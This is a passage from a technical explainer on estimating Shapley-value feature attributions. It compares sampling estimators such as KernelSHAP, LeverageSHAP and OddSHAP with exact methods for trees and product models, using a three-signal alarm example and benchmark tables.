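where "n choose s" is the number of coalitions of that size. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that the solution to this problem is exactly the Shapley values.

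With three features, all six partial coalitions have the weight 1/6, so the alarm needs only ordinary least squares. A and B play the same role for this input, so we can write a for both of their numbers and 0.375 − 2a for C's. The sum of squares is then

2(a − 0.125)² + (0.75 − 2a)² + (2a − 0.375)² + 2(0.5 − a)²

and its derivative is 24a − 7. The minimum is at a = 7/24 = 0.292, which leaves −5/24 = −0.208 for C. These are the exact Shapley values.

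| Coalition | Actual change, v(S) − 0.625 | Change predicted by the regression | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.125 | 0.292 | −0.167 |
| B | 0.125 | 0.292 | −0.167 |
| C | −0.375 | −0.208 | −0.167 |
| A, B | 0.375 | 0.583 | −0.208 |
| A, C | −0.125 | 0.083 | −0.208 |
| B, C | −0.125 | 0.083 | −0.208 |

The regression predicts all six changes badly because the alarm is not additive, but its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weights and the constraint on the total ensure this as long as all the coalitions are present, even when the fit is poor.

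Using all the coalitions in the regression saves no computation, so KernelSHAP samples them with probabilities proportional to k(S) and solves the regression on the sample. The quality of the fit now matters, because the gaps between the fit and the value function no longer balance exactly. If the value function is additive, a small sample is enough to recover the exact Shapley values. The further it is from additive, the more the estimates depend on which coalitions are in the sample.

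### Choosing which coalitions to query

KernelSHAP is more likely to sample very small and very large coalitions than mid-sized ones. With ten features, the coalitions of one feature have 2.8 times the total probability of the coalitions of five. This is a rule of thumb, though it seems sensible. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replaced it with a rule from regression theory and called the result LeverageSHAP.

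The leverage score of a row in a regression measures how much information the row provides that the others do not. Sampling rows in proportion to their scores gives a nearly optimal fit from relatively few rows. Computing the scores normally requires going through all the rows, which is infeasible with 2ⁿ of them. Musco and Witter proved that in this regression the score of a coalition with s features is 1/(n choose s). All sizes therefore have the same total score, so one can sample by picking a size from 1 to n − 1 uniformly at random and then picking a random coalition of that size. The regression keeps the weights k(S), adjusted for the new sampling probabilities.

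This gave LeverageSHAP a guarantee that KernelSHAP lacked at the time. With a number of queries that grows roughly as n log n, the weighted sum of squares is within a chosen factor, 1 + ε, of the minimum. The squared error of the attributions is then at most ε · γ times the squared size of the true attributions, where γ measures how badly an additive model fits the value function. In the paper's experiments, the errors of both LeverageSHAP and KernelSHAP rose with γ.

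LeverageSHAP also uses two techniques that the SHAP software had already adopted for KernelSHAP. It samples without replacement, so it never evaluates the same coalition twice. It also uses paired sampling, which means that whenever the sample includes a coalition S, it also includes the complement, all the features outside S. This is equivalent to reversing an ordering. The ordering A, B, C passes through {A} and {A, B}, and its reverse passes through their complements, {C} and {B, C}.

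The alarm has only six partial coalitions, so we can check the effect of pairing across all fifteen ways to query four of them. In each of the three that consist of two complementary pairs, the regression's squared errors for A, B and C add up to 0.0026. In the other twelve, they add up to 0.039 on average, about fifteen times as much.

Musco and Witter tested the methods on eight datasets, using tree models because their exact Shapley values are available. On census income data, with ten queries per feature, the mean squared error relative to the size of the attributions was 0.060 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.010 for the SHAP software's improved version and 0.004 for LeverageSHAP. Across the datasets, LeverageSHAP's error was about half that of the improved version. When they switched the techniques off one at a time, they found that pairing reduced the error by a factor of about four or more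 at every budget. Avoiding repeats usually halved the error when there were few features, and helped more as the budget approached 2ⁿ, but it made little difference when there were many features.

### Why pairing works

Pairing was standard practice for years before anyone could explain in general why it works so well. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) gave a partial explanation in *PolySHAP*. They proved that KernelSHAP with paired samples returns exactly the same estimates as a larger regression that also has a term for every pair of features, so the user gets the benefit of those extra terms without fitting them.

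Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, then found the underlying reason. Write Sᶜ for the complement of S. Any value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part:

odd(S) = (v(S) − v(Sᶜ)) / 2

even(S) = (v(S) + v(Sᶜ)) / 2

Replacing a coalition with its complement flips the sign of the odd part and leaves the even part unchanged. The Shapley values of v depend only on the odd part.

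| S | Sᶜ | v(S) | v(Sᶜ) | odd(S) | even(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | A, B, C | 0.625 | 1 | −0.1875 | 0.8125 |
| A | B, C | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| B | A, C | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| C | A, B | 0.25 | 1 | −0.375 | 0.625 |

In the ordering A, B, C, signal C joins last and contributes 0, because the odd part falls by 0.1875 (from 0.375 to 0.1875) and the even part rises by the same amount (from 0.625 to 0.8125). In the reverse ordering, C joins first and contributes −0.375, because both parts fall by 0.1875. Averaging the two orderings cancels the changes in the even part and leaves −0.1875.

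The same cancellation happens in any game. If feature i joins coalition P in one ordering, then in the reverse ordering it joins the complement of P ∪ {i} and forms the complement of P. The even part has the same value for a coalition and its complement, so adding i changes it by opposite amounts in the two orderings. Every ordering has a reverse, so these changes cancel and the even part contributes nothing to any Shapley value.

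This explains why pairing helps. The averages −0.1875, −0.25 and −0.1875 are C's contributions under the odd part alone. The rest of the variation among the six orderings came from the even part, which adds noise without affecting the answer. In a regression with paired samples, the sum of squares also splits into two separate problems, one for each part, so errors in fitting the even part cannot affect the attributions. Fumagalli and Butler's group used this to settle a conjecture from the PolySHAP paper. With pairing, a regression that includes interactions among up to k features, where k is odd, gives the same estimates as one that includes interactions among up to k + 1.

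With pairing, m queries yield only m/2 observations of the odd part, and those cover fewer independently chosen coalitions. If the value function had almost no even part, pairing would remove little noise to make up for this. Fumagalli and colleagues therefore don't claim that pairing always helps, although the unpaired versions did worse on every dataset in their comparison with 10,000 queries.

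### Fitting a proxy and correcting it

KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP fit an additive model to the value function, but most machine learning models are far from additive. An obvious improvement is to fit a more flexible proxy to the queried values and compute the proxy's Shapley values. The proxy takes yes/no flags for which features are known and outputs an approximation of v(S). Gradient-boosted trees, sequences of small decision trees that each reduce the errors of the ones before, are a popular choice because their exact Shapley values are quick to compute.

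More queries may not bring an estimate to the exact Shapley values. An estimator is consistent if it reaches them as the budget grows to include all 2ⁿ coalitions. (Lundberg and Lee use "consistency" for an unrelated property.) KernelSHAP is consistent, as the regression on the alarm's six partial coalitions shows.

Suppose instead that we fit the alarm's values with trees that have only one split each. This proxy can add the separate effects of A, B and C but cannot represent interactions. If it fits all eight coalition values as closely as possible, with equal weight on each, its attributions are 0.281, 0.281 and −0.219. The exact values are 0.292, 0.292 and −0.208. The estimates are wrong even though the fit used every coalition value, and they don't add up to 0.375. KernelSHAP also fits an additive model, but its weights and constraint make the coefficients correct. Deeper trees would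 reduce the error, but in general a proxy that cannot reproduce the value function exactly is not guaranteed to give the exact attributions.

RegressionMSR, the method that Witter and colleagues proposed, restores consistency with a correction. Let f be the proxy. By linearity,

φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(f) + φᵢ(v − f)

The first term is exact. The method estimates the second by applying maximum sample reuse to the gaps v(S) − f(S) at the queried coalitions. That technique is noisy when the values are large, but the gaps are small if the proxy fits well. In the alarm example, the Shapley value of the gaps is 0.0104 for each signal, and adding it to the proxy's attributions gives the exact values.

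If the same queries are used to fit the trees and to correct them, the gaps will look too small, because the trees already fit those queries closely. The estimate is still consistent, but it is biased towards the proxy's attributions. Witter and colleagues avoid this bias with cross-fitting. They divide the queries into ten parts, fit the trees on nine, compute the correction on the tenth, repeat this for each part and average the results. Skipping cross-fitting made the tree version 2.6 to 9.9 times faster but typically increased its error by a factor of 1.8. With an additive proxy and no cross-fitting, the correction is always zero, and the method is identical to LeverageSHAP.

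On eight datasets with 40 queries per feature, the mean relative squared error was 0.00014 for the tree version of RegressionMSR, compared with 0.00046 for LeverageSHAP, 0.00088 for KernelSHAP and 0.0015 for permutation sampling. With small query budgets, the tree version did worse than KernelSHAP because it had too little data to learn from.

Those results may also overstate the accuracy of a method based on trees. For the datasets with 30 or more features, the researchers explained a random forest because they needed exact values to compare against. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes exact values for neural networks on datasets where this was previously infeasible, which allows a fairer test. LeverageSHAP again beat KernelSHAP, but the tree version of RegressionMSR did well on some datasets and poorly on others.

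### Adding interactions to the regression

PolySHAP makes KernelSHAP's regression more flexible by adding terms for interactions between features. It keeps the same weights and a constraint on the total. The term for a set of features T counts only when every feature in T is known. After the fit, PolySHAP divides each interaction's coefficient equally among the features in it and adds each share to that feature's own coefficient.

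For the alarm, the coefficients for the single signals are 0.125 for A, 0.125 for B and −0.375 for C. Each pair has a coefficient of 0.125, as does the interaction among all three signals. Signal A gets its own 0.125, half of 0.125 from each of its two pairs, and a third of 0.125 from the three-way interaction, or 0.292 in total. Štrumbelj and Kononenko divided interactions the same way, but here the interactions are estimated. Fumagalli and colleagues proved that the method is consistent whichever interactions the user includes, so it needs no separate correction.

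In tests of PolySHAP on 15 tasks, adding interactions improved the estimates whenever the query budget was large enough to fit them. With pairing, the improvement started only with three-feature interactions, because pairing already accounts for the two-way terms. The regression needs more queries than terms, and the number of terms grows quickly with the number of features. Including all single features, pairs and triples takes 469 terms with 14 features and 171,801 with 101. On tasks with 60 or more features, PolySHAP could include only a small share of the triples, and the gains were modest.

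OddSHAP, from *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, gets around this by fitting only the odd part and only the interactions that seem to matter.

1. Query m coalitions in complementary pairs, and compute the odd part for each pair.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the queried values, and use them to find the strongest interactions among an odd number of features.
3. Fit a weighted regression to the odd part, with one term for each feature and one for each selected interaction. By default, the total number of terms is a tenth of the number of queries.
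4. Compute the Shapley values of the fitted function.

The products that PolySHAP uses are neither odd nor even, so OddSHAP uses Fourier terms instead. The Fourier term for a set T equals 1 if S contains an even number of T's members and −1 if it contains an odd number. When T has an odd number of members, the term is an odd function. The alarm has eight Fourier terms, but only the ones for A, B, C and the set of all three are odd, so four coefficients determine all the attributions. The three single terms give 0.281, 0.281 and −0.219, the same values as the one-split trees. The three-way term adds the missing 0.0104 to each attribution.

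OddSHAP uses its trees only to choose which interactions to include. The estimates come from the regression, which is consistent for any choice. But if the budget is below ten queries per feature, the regression would have too little data, so OddSHAP returns the trees' own Shapley values without correction.

### The 2026 accuracy benchmark

Fumagalli and Butler's group presented OddSHAP at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 and compared eleven estimators on eight tasks. Each task involved 30 predictions and about 100 queries per feature. The table gives the mean squared error for four of the estimators.

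| Task | Features | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (DistilBERT) | 14 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Property prices (Estate) | 15 | 5.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Image patches (ViT16) | 16 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Breast tumours (Cancer) | 30 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
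| Synthetic (IL60) | 60 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Synthetic (CG60) | 60 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Health survey (NHANES) | 79 | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Crime rates (Crime) | 101 | 2.7 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Average rank | | 5.62 | 3.25 | 2.62 | 1.50 |

The outputs have different scales, so the errors are comparable only within a row. OddSHAP has the best average rank and the lowest error on the four tasks with the most features. It comes second on the other four, behind RegressionMSR on the film reviews and the images, PolySHAP with three-way interactions on property prices (error 3.2 × 10⁻⁷), and a fractional factorial design on the tumour data (error 6.4 × 10⁻⁷). The factorial design queries a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. That assumption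 seems to suit tree models but not neural networks, because the design did worse than permutation sampling on the film reviews and the images.

OddSHAP's advantage over LeverageSHAP also varies by model type, which the average ranks don't show. Six of the eight tasks use boosted tree models, and on these OddSHAP's error is between 4 and almost 700 times lower. On the two neural networks it is only 1.7 and 2.7 times lower. Both networks have few enough features for exact calculation, so the benchmark provides no evidence about neural networks with dozens or hundreds of features.

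The benchmark also shows how much RegressionMSR's correction matters, because it includes the same kind of tree proxy without the correction. The uncorrected proxy's error was higher on all eight tasks, from 1.4 times as high on the tumour data to about 12 times as high on the film reviews. But the correction can't make up for a poor proxy. On the tumour data, RegressionMSR had nearly three times the error of permutation sampling.

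Adding interactions to OddSHAP improves its estimates only up to a point. With 10,000 queries and about 1,000 terms, its error was at most a sixth of LeverageSHAP's on every dataset, but adding many more terms eventually caused overfitting and raised the error again. The regression time also grows with the cube of the budget, so Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions when the budget is large.

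All these figures measure estimation error, not faithfulness to the model.

### Later estimators

Several more estimators appeared later in 2026. Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start from a formula that Guillermo Owen published in 1972. It gives feature i's Shapley value as its expected contribution when every other feature joins independently with probability t, averaged over all t from 0 to 1. Their method estimates the expected contribution at 11 or 21 evenly spaced values of t and spreads its queries over coalitions of different sizes. They compared it with KernelSHAP and LeverageSHAP, among others, but not with RegressionMSR or OddSHAP, so its place in the ranking is unclear.

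A bigger change is to choose each query based on the answers so far. All the estimators above fix their sampling rule in advance and treat the features alike, even if early queries show that most features hardly matter. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) fits a Gaussian process to the queried coalitions, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a measure of uncertainty for every coalition not yet queried. The model treats two coalitions as similar if they differ in few features, and it learns how much each feature counts in that comparison. The method then queries the coalition expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values, updates the model and repeats.

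This Gaussian-process method is meant for cases in which a single query is very expensive, such as retraining a model without some of its features. The calculations between queries are slow, and one run of 2,048 queries could take up to 23 hours. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, November 2026) made the method 233 to 1,634 times faster with about the same accuracy. It models only the odd part and chooses complementary pairs, which halves the data the Gaussian process has to handle. It also re-estimates feature importance only when the number of queries reaches a power of two.

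Rundel and colleagues compared ShapleyOG with six other estimators on 15 tasks with 13 to 111 features. Its average rank was between 1.3 and 1.5 at every budget from 256 to 8,192 queries, while OddSHAP's was between 2.0 and 2.6. ShapleyOG sometimes needed only about half as many queries as OddSHAP to reach the same accuracy. It came second or third at some budgets on tasks with up to 20 features, and its average rank was around 3 on a forest fire dataset with 13 features. They don't know why the other methods do better on these tasks.

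The better choice depends on how long a query takes. At 0.01 seconds per query, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner, because selecting queries took up most of ShapleyOG's running time. At 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate for the same total time. Its own calculations took less than a minute for 1,024 queries, even with 111 features, but about 15 minutes for 8,192 queries on the larger tasks.

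With few features, estimation may be unnecessary. The film review task has 16,384 coalitions, only about eleven times the benchmark's budget for it, and querying all of them removes the estimation error. For models with more features and a budget below ten queries per feature, LeverageSHAP is a sensible default, because methods that rely on trees have too little data to fit the trees well.

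## Faster computation for trees, neural networks and repeated use

The estimators above only query the model. Attributions can often be computed much faster by using knowledge of how the model computes its output, because many models are sums of simple parts. Shapley values are linear, so a feature's attribution for the whole model is the sum of its attributions for the parts, and a part that uses few features has few coalitions to consider.

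### Linear models

In a linear model, f(x) = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ, every part uses a single feature. Revealing feature i moves the output by the same amount whatever else is known, which gives the marginal attribution already used for the LendingClub model, with μᵢ as the feature's background average:

φᵢ = βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

Suppose a loan model adds 0.03 to the log-odds of default for each percentage point of interest. If a loan's interest rate is 15% and the average is 12%, the rate's attribution is 0.09.

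The conditional version is harder to compute even here. Chen and colleagues describe a method that assumes the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. It uses sampling to estimate two matrices per feature once, then computes attributions for any input almost instantly. The attributions are biased when the data are not normal, as is usually the case.

### Two versions of TreeSHAP

A decision tree applies yes/no tests to its input and outputs the value at the leaf it reaches. We can write the alarm as a tree that first checks C and outputs 1 if it is on, then checks A and outputs 0 if it is off, and finally checks B.

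An older method, due to Saabas, follows the input down the tree and, at each split, credits the feature used with the change in the average output. For A = 1, B = 1, C = 0, the average goes from 0.625 to 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so C gets −0.375, A gets 0.25 and B gets 0.5. The method uses only one of the six feature orderings, and a tree that split on B before A would swap their shares. TreeSHAP, introduced in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), averages over all orderings without listing them.

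TreeSHAP has two versions, which handle splits on removed features differently. The path-dependent version follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way. The interventional version fills in the feature from a background record and averages over the background records, which gives exact marginal attributions for that background set.

If the signals are independent, both versions again give 0.292, 0.292 and −0.208. They differ when B always copies A, as in the earlier example. Every training record that reaches the question about B then has B on, so removing B does not change the prediction in the path-dependent version.

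| Method, for the alarm "(A and B) or C" | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional, either tree | 0.208 | 0.208 | −0.167 |
| Exact conditional values | 0.167 | 0.167 | −0.083 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about A before B | 0.375 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Path-dependent, tree asks about B before A | 0 | 0.375 | −0.125 |

The last two rows describe trees with identical outputs for every possible input. (With a perfect copy, a training algorithm would have no reason to ask about both signals. A few records in which they differ could give it one, and would barely change the numbers.)

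The interventional version therefore shows how the output depends on the values fed into the model, however the tree is arranged. The path-dependent version shows how the expected output changes as feature values become known at this particular tree's splits, using the tree's training counts. Its designers meant it as a quick approximation to the conditional version, but in this example it matches neither the conditional nor the marginal values.

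More data doesn't fix this. In *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) constructed two trees that compute the same function of two features and that a training algorithm would be almost equally likely to produce. For inputs in a region holding 27% of the data, the path-dependent attributions are −0.49 and −0.25 for one tree and −0.29 and −0.45 for the other, so the features' ranking by magnitude reverses. The marginal attributions are −0.40 and −0.35 for both trees.

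### Why trees are fast

Interventional TreeSHAP computes attributions for each leaf and adds them up. Suppose the background record is A = 0, B = 0, C = 1. For each coalition, the tree receives a mixture of the input and this record. The mixture reaches the leaf "C off, A on, B on" only if all three values come from the input, so A, B and C each get a third of that leaf's output of 1. The mixture reaches the leaf "C on" only if C comes from the record, so revealing C removes that leaf's output of 1, and C gets −1. The other leaves output 0. The totals are 0.333 for A, 0.333 for B and −0.667 for C, the same as in the earlier table of reference inputs.

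In general, suppose a leaf has output *c*, and reaching it requires *a* specific features to come from the input and *b* others to come from the record. Each of the *a* features gets *c* · (*a* − 1)! *b*! / (*a* + *b*)!, and each of the *b* features gets −*c* · *a*! (*b* − 1)! / (*a* + *b*)!. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) attributes the method's speed mainly to this result. Each leaf acts as a logical AND, whose Shapley values can be computed without summing over coalitions.

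The path-dependent version makes one pass down the tree and tracks the share of coalitions of each size that reaches each leaf. It has to track each size separately because a coalition's Shapley weight depends on its size.

For T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, n features and R background records, the running times for one explanation grow as follows.

| Method | Running time |
|---|---|
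| Shapley formula applied directly to the trees | T · L · n · 2ⁿ |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | T · L · D² |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | T · L · R |
| Precomputed tables for symmetric trees | T · log L, after a one-time calculation |

Neither version of TreeSHAP has an exponential term in its running time. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) compares TreeSHAP with sampling on a kidney disease model with 333 features. In the paper's experiments, sampling would have needed almost two days of processor time to bring the variation between estimates below 1% of the tenth-largest feature's impact. TreeSHAP has no sampling variation for a given background dataset.

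The interventional version slows down as the background dataset grows, and the software's documentation recommends using 100 to 1,000 records. Filom's group avoids this slowdown for symmetric trees, which apply the same split at every node on a level. The CatBoost library builds such trees, usually with a depth of 6 to 10, so each tree uses at most as many features as it has levels of splits. The training counts at the leaves then provide all the probabilities needed to compute the marginal values. The algorithm computes the attributions for every leaf once, stores them, and looks them up for each new input.

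These exact results apply to the sum of the trees' outputs, which for a classifier is usually the log-odds. TreeSHAP can also explain a non-linear transformation of that sum, such as the model's loss, by combining the interventional calculation with an approximation from DeepSHAP, a method for neural networks.

### Neural networks

A neural network passes its input through a chain of layers, so linearity alone doesn't break it into simple parts. DeepLIFT, the basis of DeepSHAP, runs the input and a baseline through the network and records the difference in each unit's activation. It works backwards from the output, dividing each unit's difference among the units that feed into it, until it reaches the features. DeepSHAP repeats this for many baselines and averages the results to approximate marginal attributions. Computation time grows only with the size of the network and the number of baselines.

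The method assumes that dividing credit separately at each layer and chaining the results gives a fair division for the whole network. This can fail in a very small network. ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so the network x − ReLU(x − y) outputs the smaller of x and y. With x = 2, y = 1 and a baseline of zeros, neither input raises the output on its own, but together they raise it from 0 to 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

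DeepLIFT's Rescale rule treats each unit as a straight line between its baseline and actual values. In the network x − ReLU(x − y), the hidden unit's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so the rule replaces ReLU(x − y) with x − y. This reduces the network to y, which gets all the credit. The attributions still add up to 1, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake. A second rule, RevealCancel, separates positive from negative contributions and gets this case right, but Chen and colleagues describe both rules as approximations to Shapley values.

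Other methods reduce the error but have drawbacks. Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation models the inputs to each layer as normally distributed across random coalitions. It had less bias than DeepLIFT in tests, but it needs up to n² model evaluations and wrongly treats the inputs to hidden units as independent. Shapley Explanation Networks restrict each hidden unit to a few inputs, typically two to four, so that exact calculation within a unit is fast. The attributions are exact with one hidden layer, but adding layers to improve the model's predictions makes them approximate.

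### QuadraSHAP and models built from products

Some models multiply the effects of their features. A Cox model, which is standard in survival analysis, gives a patient's relative risk as a product of one factor per feature. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to replace the sum over coalitions with an integral over a single variable.

If every absent feature has a factor of 1 and feature j has a factor of uⱼ when present, then

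φᵢ = (uᵢ − 1) ∫₀¹ Π (1 − t + t·uⱼ) dt

where the product runs over all features except i. This is Owen's formula from the previous section, in which every other feature joins independently with probability t. Each one's average factor is then 1 − t + t·uⱼ, and the average of a product of independent factors is the product of their averages.

With two factors, 2 and 3, the coalition values are 1, 2, 3 and 6. The first feature gets (2 − 1) times the integral of 1 + 2t from 0 to 1, which is 2. The second gets (3 − 1) times the integral of 1 + t over the same range, which is 3. The two attributions add up to 5, the difference between the full coalition's value of 6 and the empty coalition's value of 1.

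The expression inside the integral is a polynomial of degree n − 1, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates it exactly by evaluating it at n/2 points, rounded up. Our example needs only one point, t = 0.5. QuadraSHAP can also use fewer points. It calculates an error bound from the factors in advance and picks enough points to keep every attribution within a chosen tolerance. For other baselines or a set of background records, it does the same calculation with different factors for the absent features and averages the results.

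Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on a Cox model for brain tumours with 396,065 features. The exact calculation used 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient on a graphics processor. With a tolerance of one millionth, the calculation needed 41 to 53 points and took 0.36 seconds. The test covered only five patients and used 30 others as background. The guarantee covers the integral, but not rounding errors or the error from using 30 patients to represent a population.

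The same approach works for Poisson regression, some kernel methods and the odds from logistic regression. It also works for trees, since each leaf is a product of yes/no conditions. Two other 2026 methods, TreeGrad-Shap and Quadrature-TreeSHAP, use the same kind of integration for path-dependent attributions.

### Training a network to produce attributions

All these methods repeat their computation for each prediction. FastSHAP instead trains a second neural network, the explainer, that takes an input and outputs all its attributions at once. Computing true Shapley values as training examples would take a lot of computation, so FastSHAP uses KernelSHAP's regression as its training objective.

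1. Draw an input at random, and a coalition S according to KernelSHAP's weights.
2. Have the explainer produce attributions for the input, and spread any gap between their sum and v(N) − v(∅) equally over the features.
3. Compare the sum of the attributions in S with v(S) − v(∅), and adjust the explainer to reduce the squared difference.

Shapley values minimise this objective for every input, so a perfect explainer would output them exactly. In practice, explainers only approximate them, and their outputs vary between training runs.

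FastSHAP also requires a fixed set of features, which is a problem for neural operators, networks that predict physical quantities such as airflow and accept measurements on any grid. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) produces a density of credit over space and adds it up over each grid cell, so one explainer can serve coarse and fine grids. The method is based on the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends Shapley's rule to infinitely many players.

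The table shows median correlations with reference attributions for a model of one-dimensional fluid flow. Integrated Gradients, a related method, adds up the model's gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The thresholded output is 1 if the prediction is closer to its actual value than to its baseline value, and 0 otherwise.

| Output explained | Grid points | KernelSHAP | RegressionMSR | Integrated Gradients | OperatorSHAP |
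|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value | 64 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Predicted value | 256 | 0.946 | 0.596 | 0.997 | 0.985 |
| Thresholded | 64 | 0.855 | 0.884 | undefined | 0.990 |
| Thresholded | 256 | 0.193 | 0.178 | undefined | 0.975 |

KernelSHAP and RegressionMSR had only 1,024 queries per explanation, or four per grid point on the larger grid, and more queries would have improved them. The reference was RegressionMSR with 300,000 queries. On the smooth output, Integrated Gradients did at least as well as OperatorSHAP and didn't require training an explainer. It fails on the thresholded output because the gradient there is zero.

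Stiller and colleagues found that OperatorSHAP had to produce 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the task and the method it replaced, before it saved more model evaluations than its training used. They acknowledge that few people outside industry need that many explanations from an unchanged model.

### Attributions without the model

*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) estimates SHAP values from a table of inputs and predictions alone, for users who cannot query the model. It uses a transformer based on the tabular model TabPFN. To train the transformer, Fonseca and Stoyanovich generated artificial datasets from random causal graphs, trained a small neural network on each, and computed that network's SHAP values, which the transformer learned to predict. The transformer can then estimate SHAP values for new tables without further training.

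No method can always recover a model's marginal attributions from this information. The two alarms described earlier, which agree whenever B copies A, would produce identical tables but have different marginal attributions. Fonseca and Stoyanovich therefore aim for the attributions most plausible given the data, which they describe as true to the data.

On 11 real datasets, the correlation between ExplainerPFN's attributions and the SHAP values of a random forest ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a median of 0.44. Accuracy fell as the number of features grew. A TabPFN model given only ten SHAP examples from the forest did better than ExplainerPFN on seven of the datasets.

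ExplainerPFN's attributions can be badly wrong for individual records. In a model of public health insurance coverage in Alabama, with age, education, income and sex as features, their overall correlation with SHAP's was 0.32, but for one 35-year-old with an income of $30,000 it was −0.999. ExplainerPFN gave three of the four features the opposite sign from SHAP. The largest discrepancy was for sex, which SHAP scored as strongly positive and ExplainerPFN as strongly negative. An applicant who received this explanation would be misled about the direction of most of the effects. Fonseca and Stoyanovich picked this record to illustrate disagreement, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur.

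### Which models allow exact values

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Many Shapley calculations are #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logical formula. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any #P-hard problem, and finding one would prove that P equals NP.

| Model and output | Exact marginal values |
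|---|---|
| Linear model; log-odds of logistic regression | Polynomial, by the closed form |
| Sum of decision trees | Polynomial, by interventional TreeSHAP |
| Cox relative risk; odds of logistic regression | Polynomial, by QuadraSHAP |
| Probability from logistic regression | #P-hard in general, even with independent features |
| Neural networks in general | #P-hard |

The polynomial-time results assume a given baseline or set of background records. Mohammadi and colleagues cite Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues for the result on probabilities, and Fonseca and Stoyanovich cite Marcelo Arenas and colleagues for neural networks. Logistic regression appears in three rows because the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities makes every feature's effect depend on all the others, so explaining the probability instead of the log-odds can make a trivial calculation intractable.

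Hardness results describe how the amount of computation grows in the worst case. They don't rule out computing exact Shapley values for a particular neural network, especially one with few features.

### Exact, sampled or learned

For linear models, tree ensembles and products, exact calculation is usually faster and more accurate than sampling if the analyst explains an output on the right scale. This is a reason to prefer tree ensembles for tabular data when they predict as well as the alternatives, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

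For other models, the choice of method depends mostly on the number of features. An analyst can often query every coalition when there are about 15 features, but with hundreds normally has to sample coalitions or group the features first, for example by treating regions of an image or sentences of a text as single players. DeepSHAP is a faster option for neural networks if some bias is acceptable.

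A learned explainer makes sense when tens of thousands of predictions or more from a stable model need explaining, or when users need explanations faster than sampling can provide them. Retraining the model can make the explainer out of date, so if the model changes every week, the explainer may never produce enough explanations to justify the computation used to train it.

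## Checking whether the estimates have settled

Estimators that sample coalitions or background records can give different attributions each time they run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit model that refuses an applicant a loan. In one run, the three largest attributions go to credit amount, existing credit lines and loan length. In another run on the same model and applicant, they go to savings, checking account status and credit history.

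Five checks help before anyone reads the numbers:

1. Confirm that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average. This catches software mistakes but says little about estimation error.
2. Compute a standard error for each attribution, and keep querying until it is small enough.
3. Redraw the background data and see how far the attributions move.
4. Test whether the order of the top features could be due to chance.
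5. For conditional attributions, find out how far the input lies from most of the training data.

### Why the total proves little

Many estimators produce the right total however bad their individual estimates are. KernelSHAP constrains its regression so that the estimates add up to that total. In permutation sampling, the contributions within each ordering already do. For example, averaging only the alarm's two orderings that begin with A gives 0.125, 0.375 and −0.125, which add up to the correct total of 0.375 although all three are wrong.

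A wrong total reveals some mistakes, such as comparing the sum of log-odds attributions with a probability. When the estimator samples each feature separately and does not force the attributions to add up to the correct total, a wrong total is also a sign of estimation error. Even then, a correct total could come from errors that cancel.

### Standard errors

In permutation sampling, each ordering gives one observation of a feature's contribution, and the estimate is the average of these observations. If T observations have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of the estimate is σ/√T, and an approximate 95% confidence interval is the estimate ± 1.96 · σ/√T.

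For each signal in the alarm, σ is 0.156, so a standard error of 0.01 takes about 243 orderings. Using each ordering together with its reverse cuts this to about 9 pairs, or 18 orderings. The average of a pair then counts as one observation. Treating the 18 orderings as independent would give a standard error of 0.037, almost four times too large. (Nobody needs to sample a model with six orderings, but the arithmetic is the same for larger ones.)

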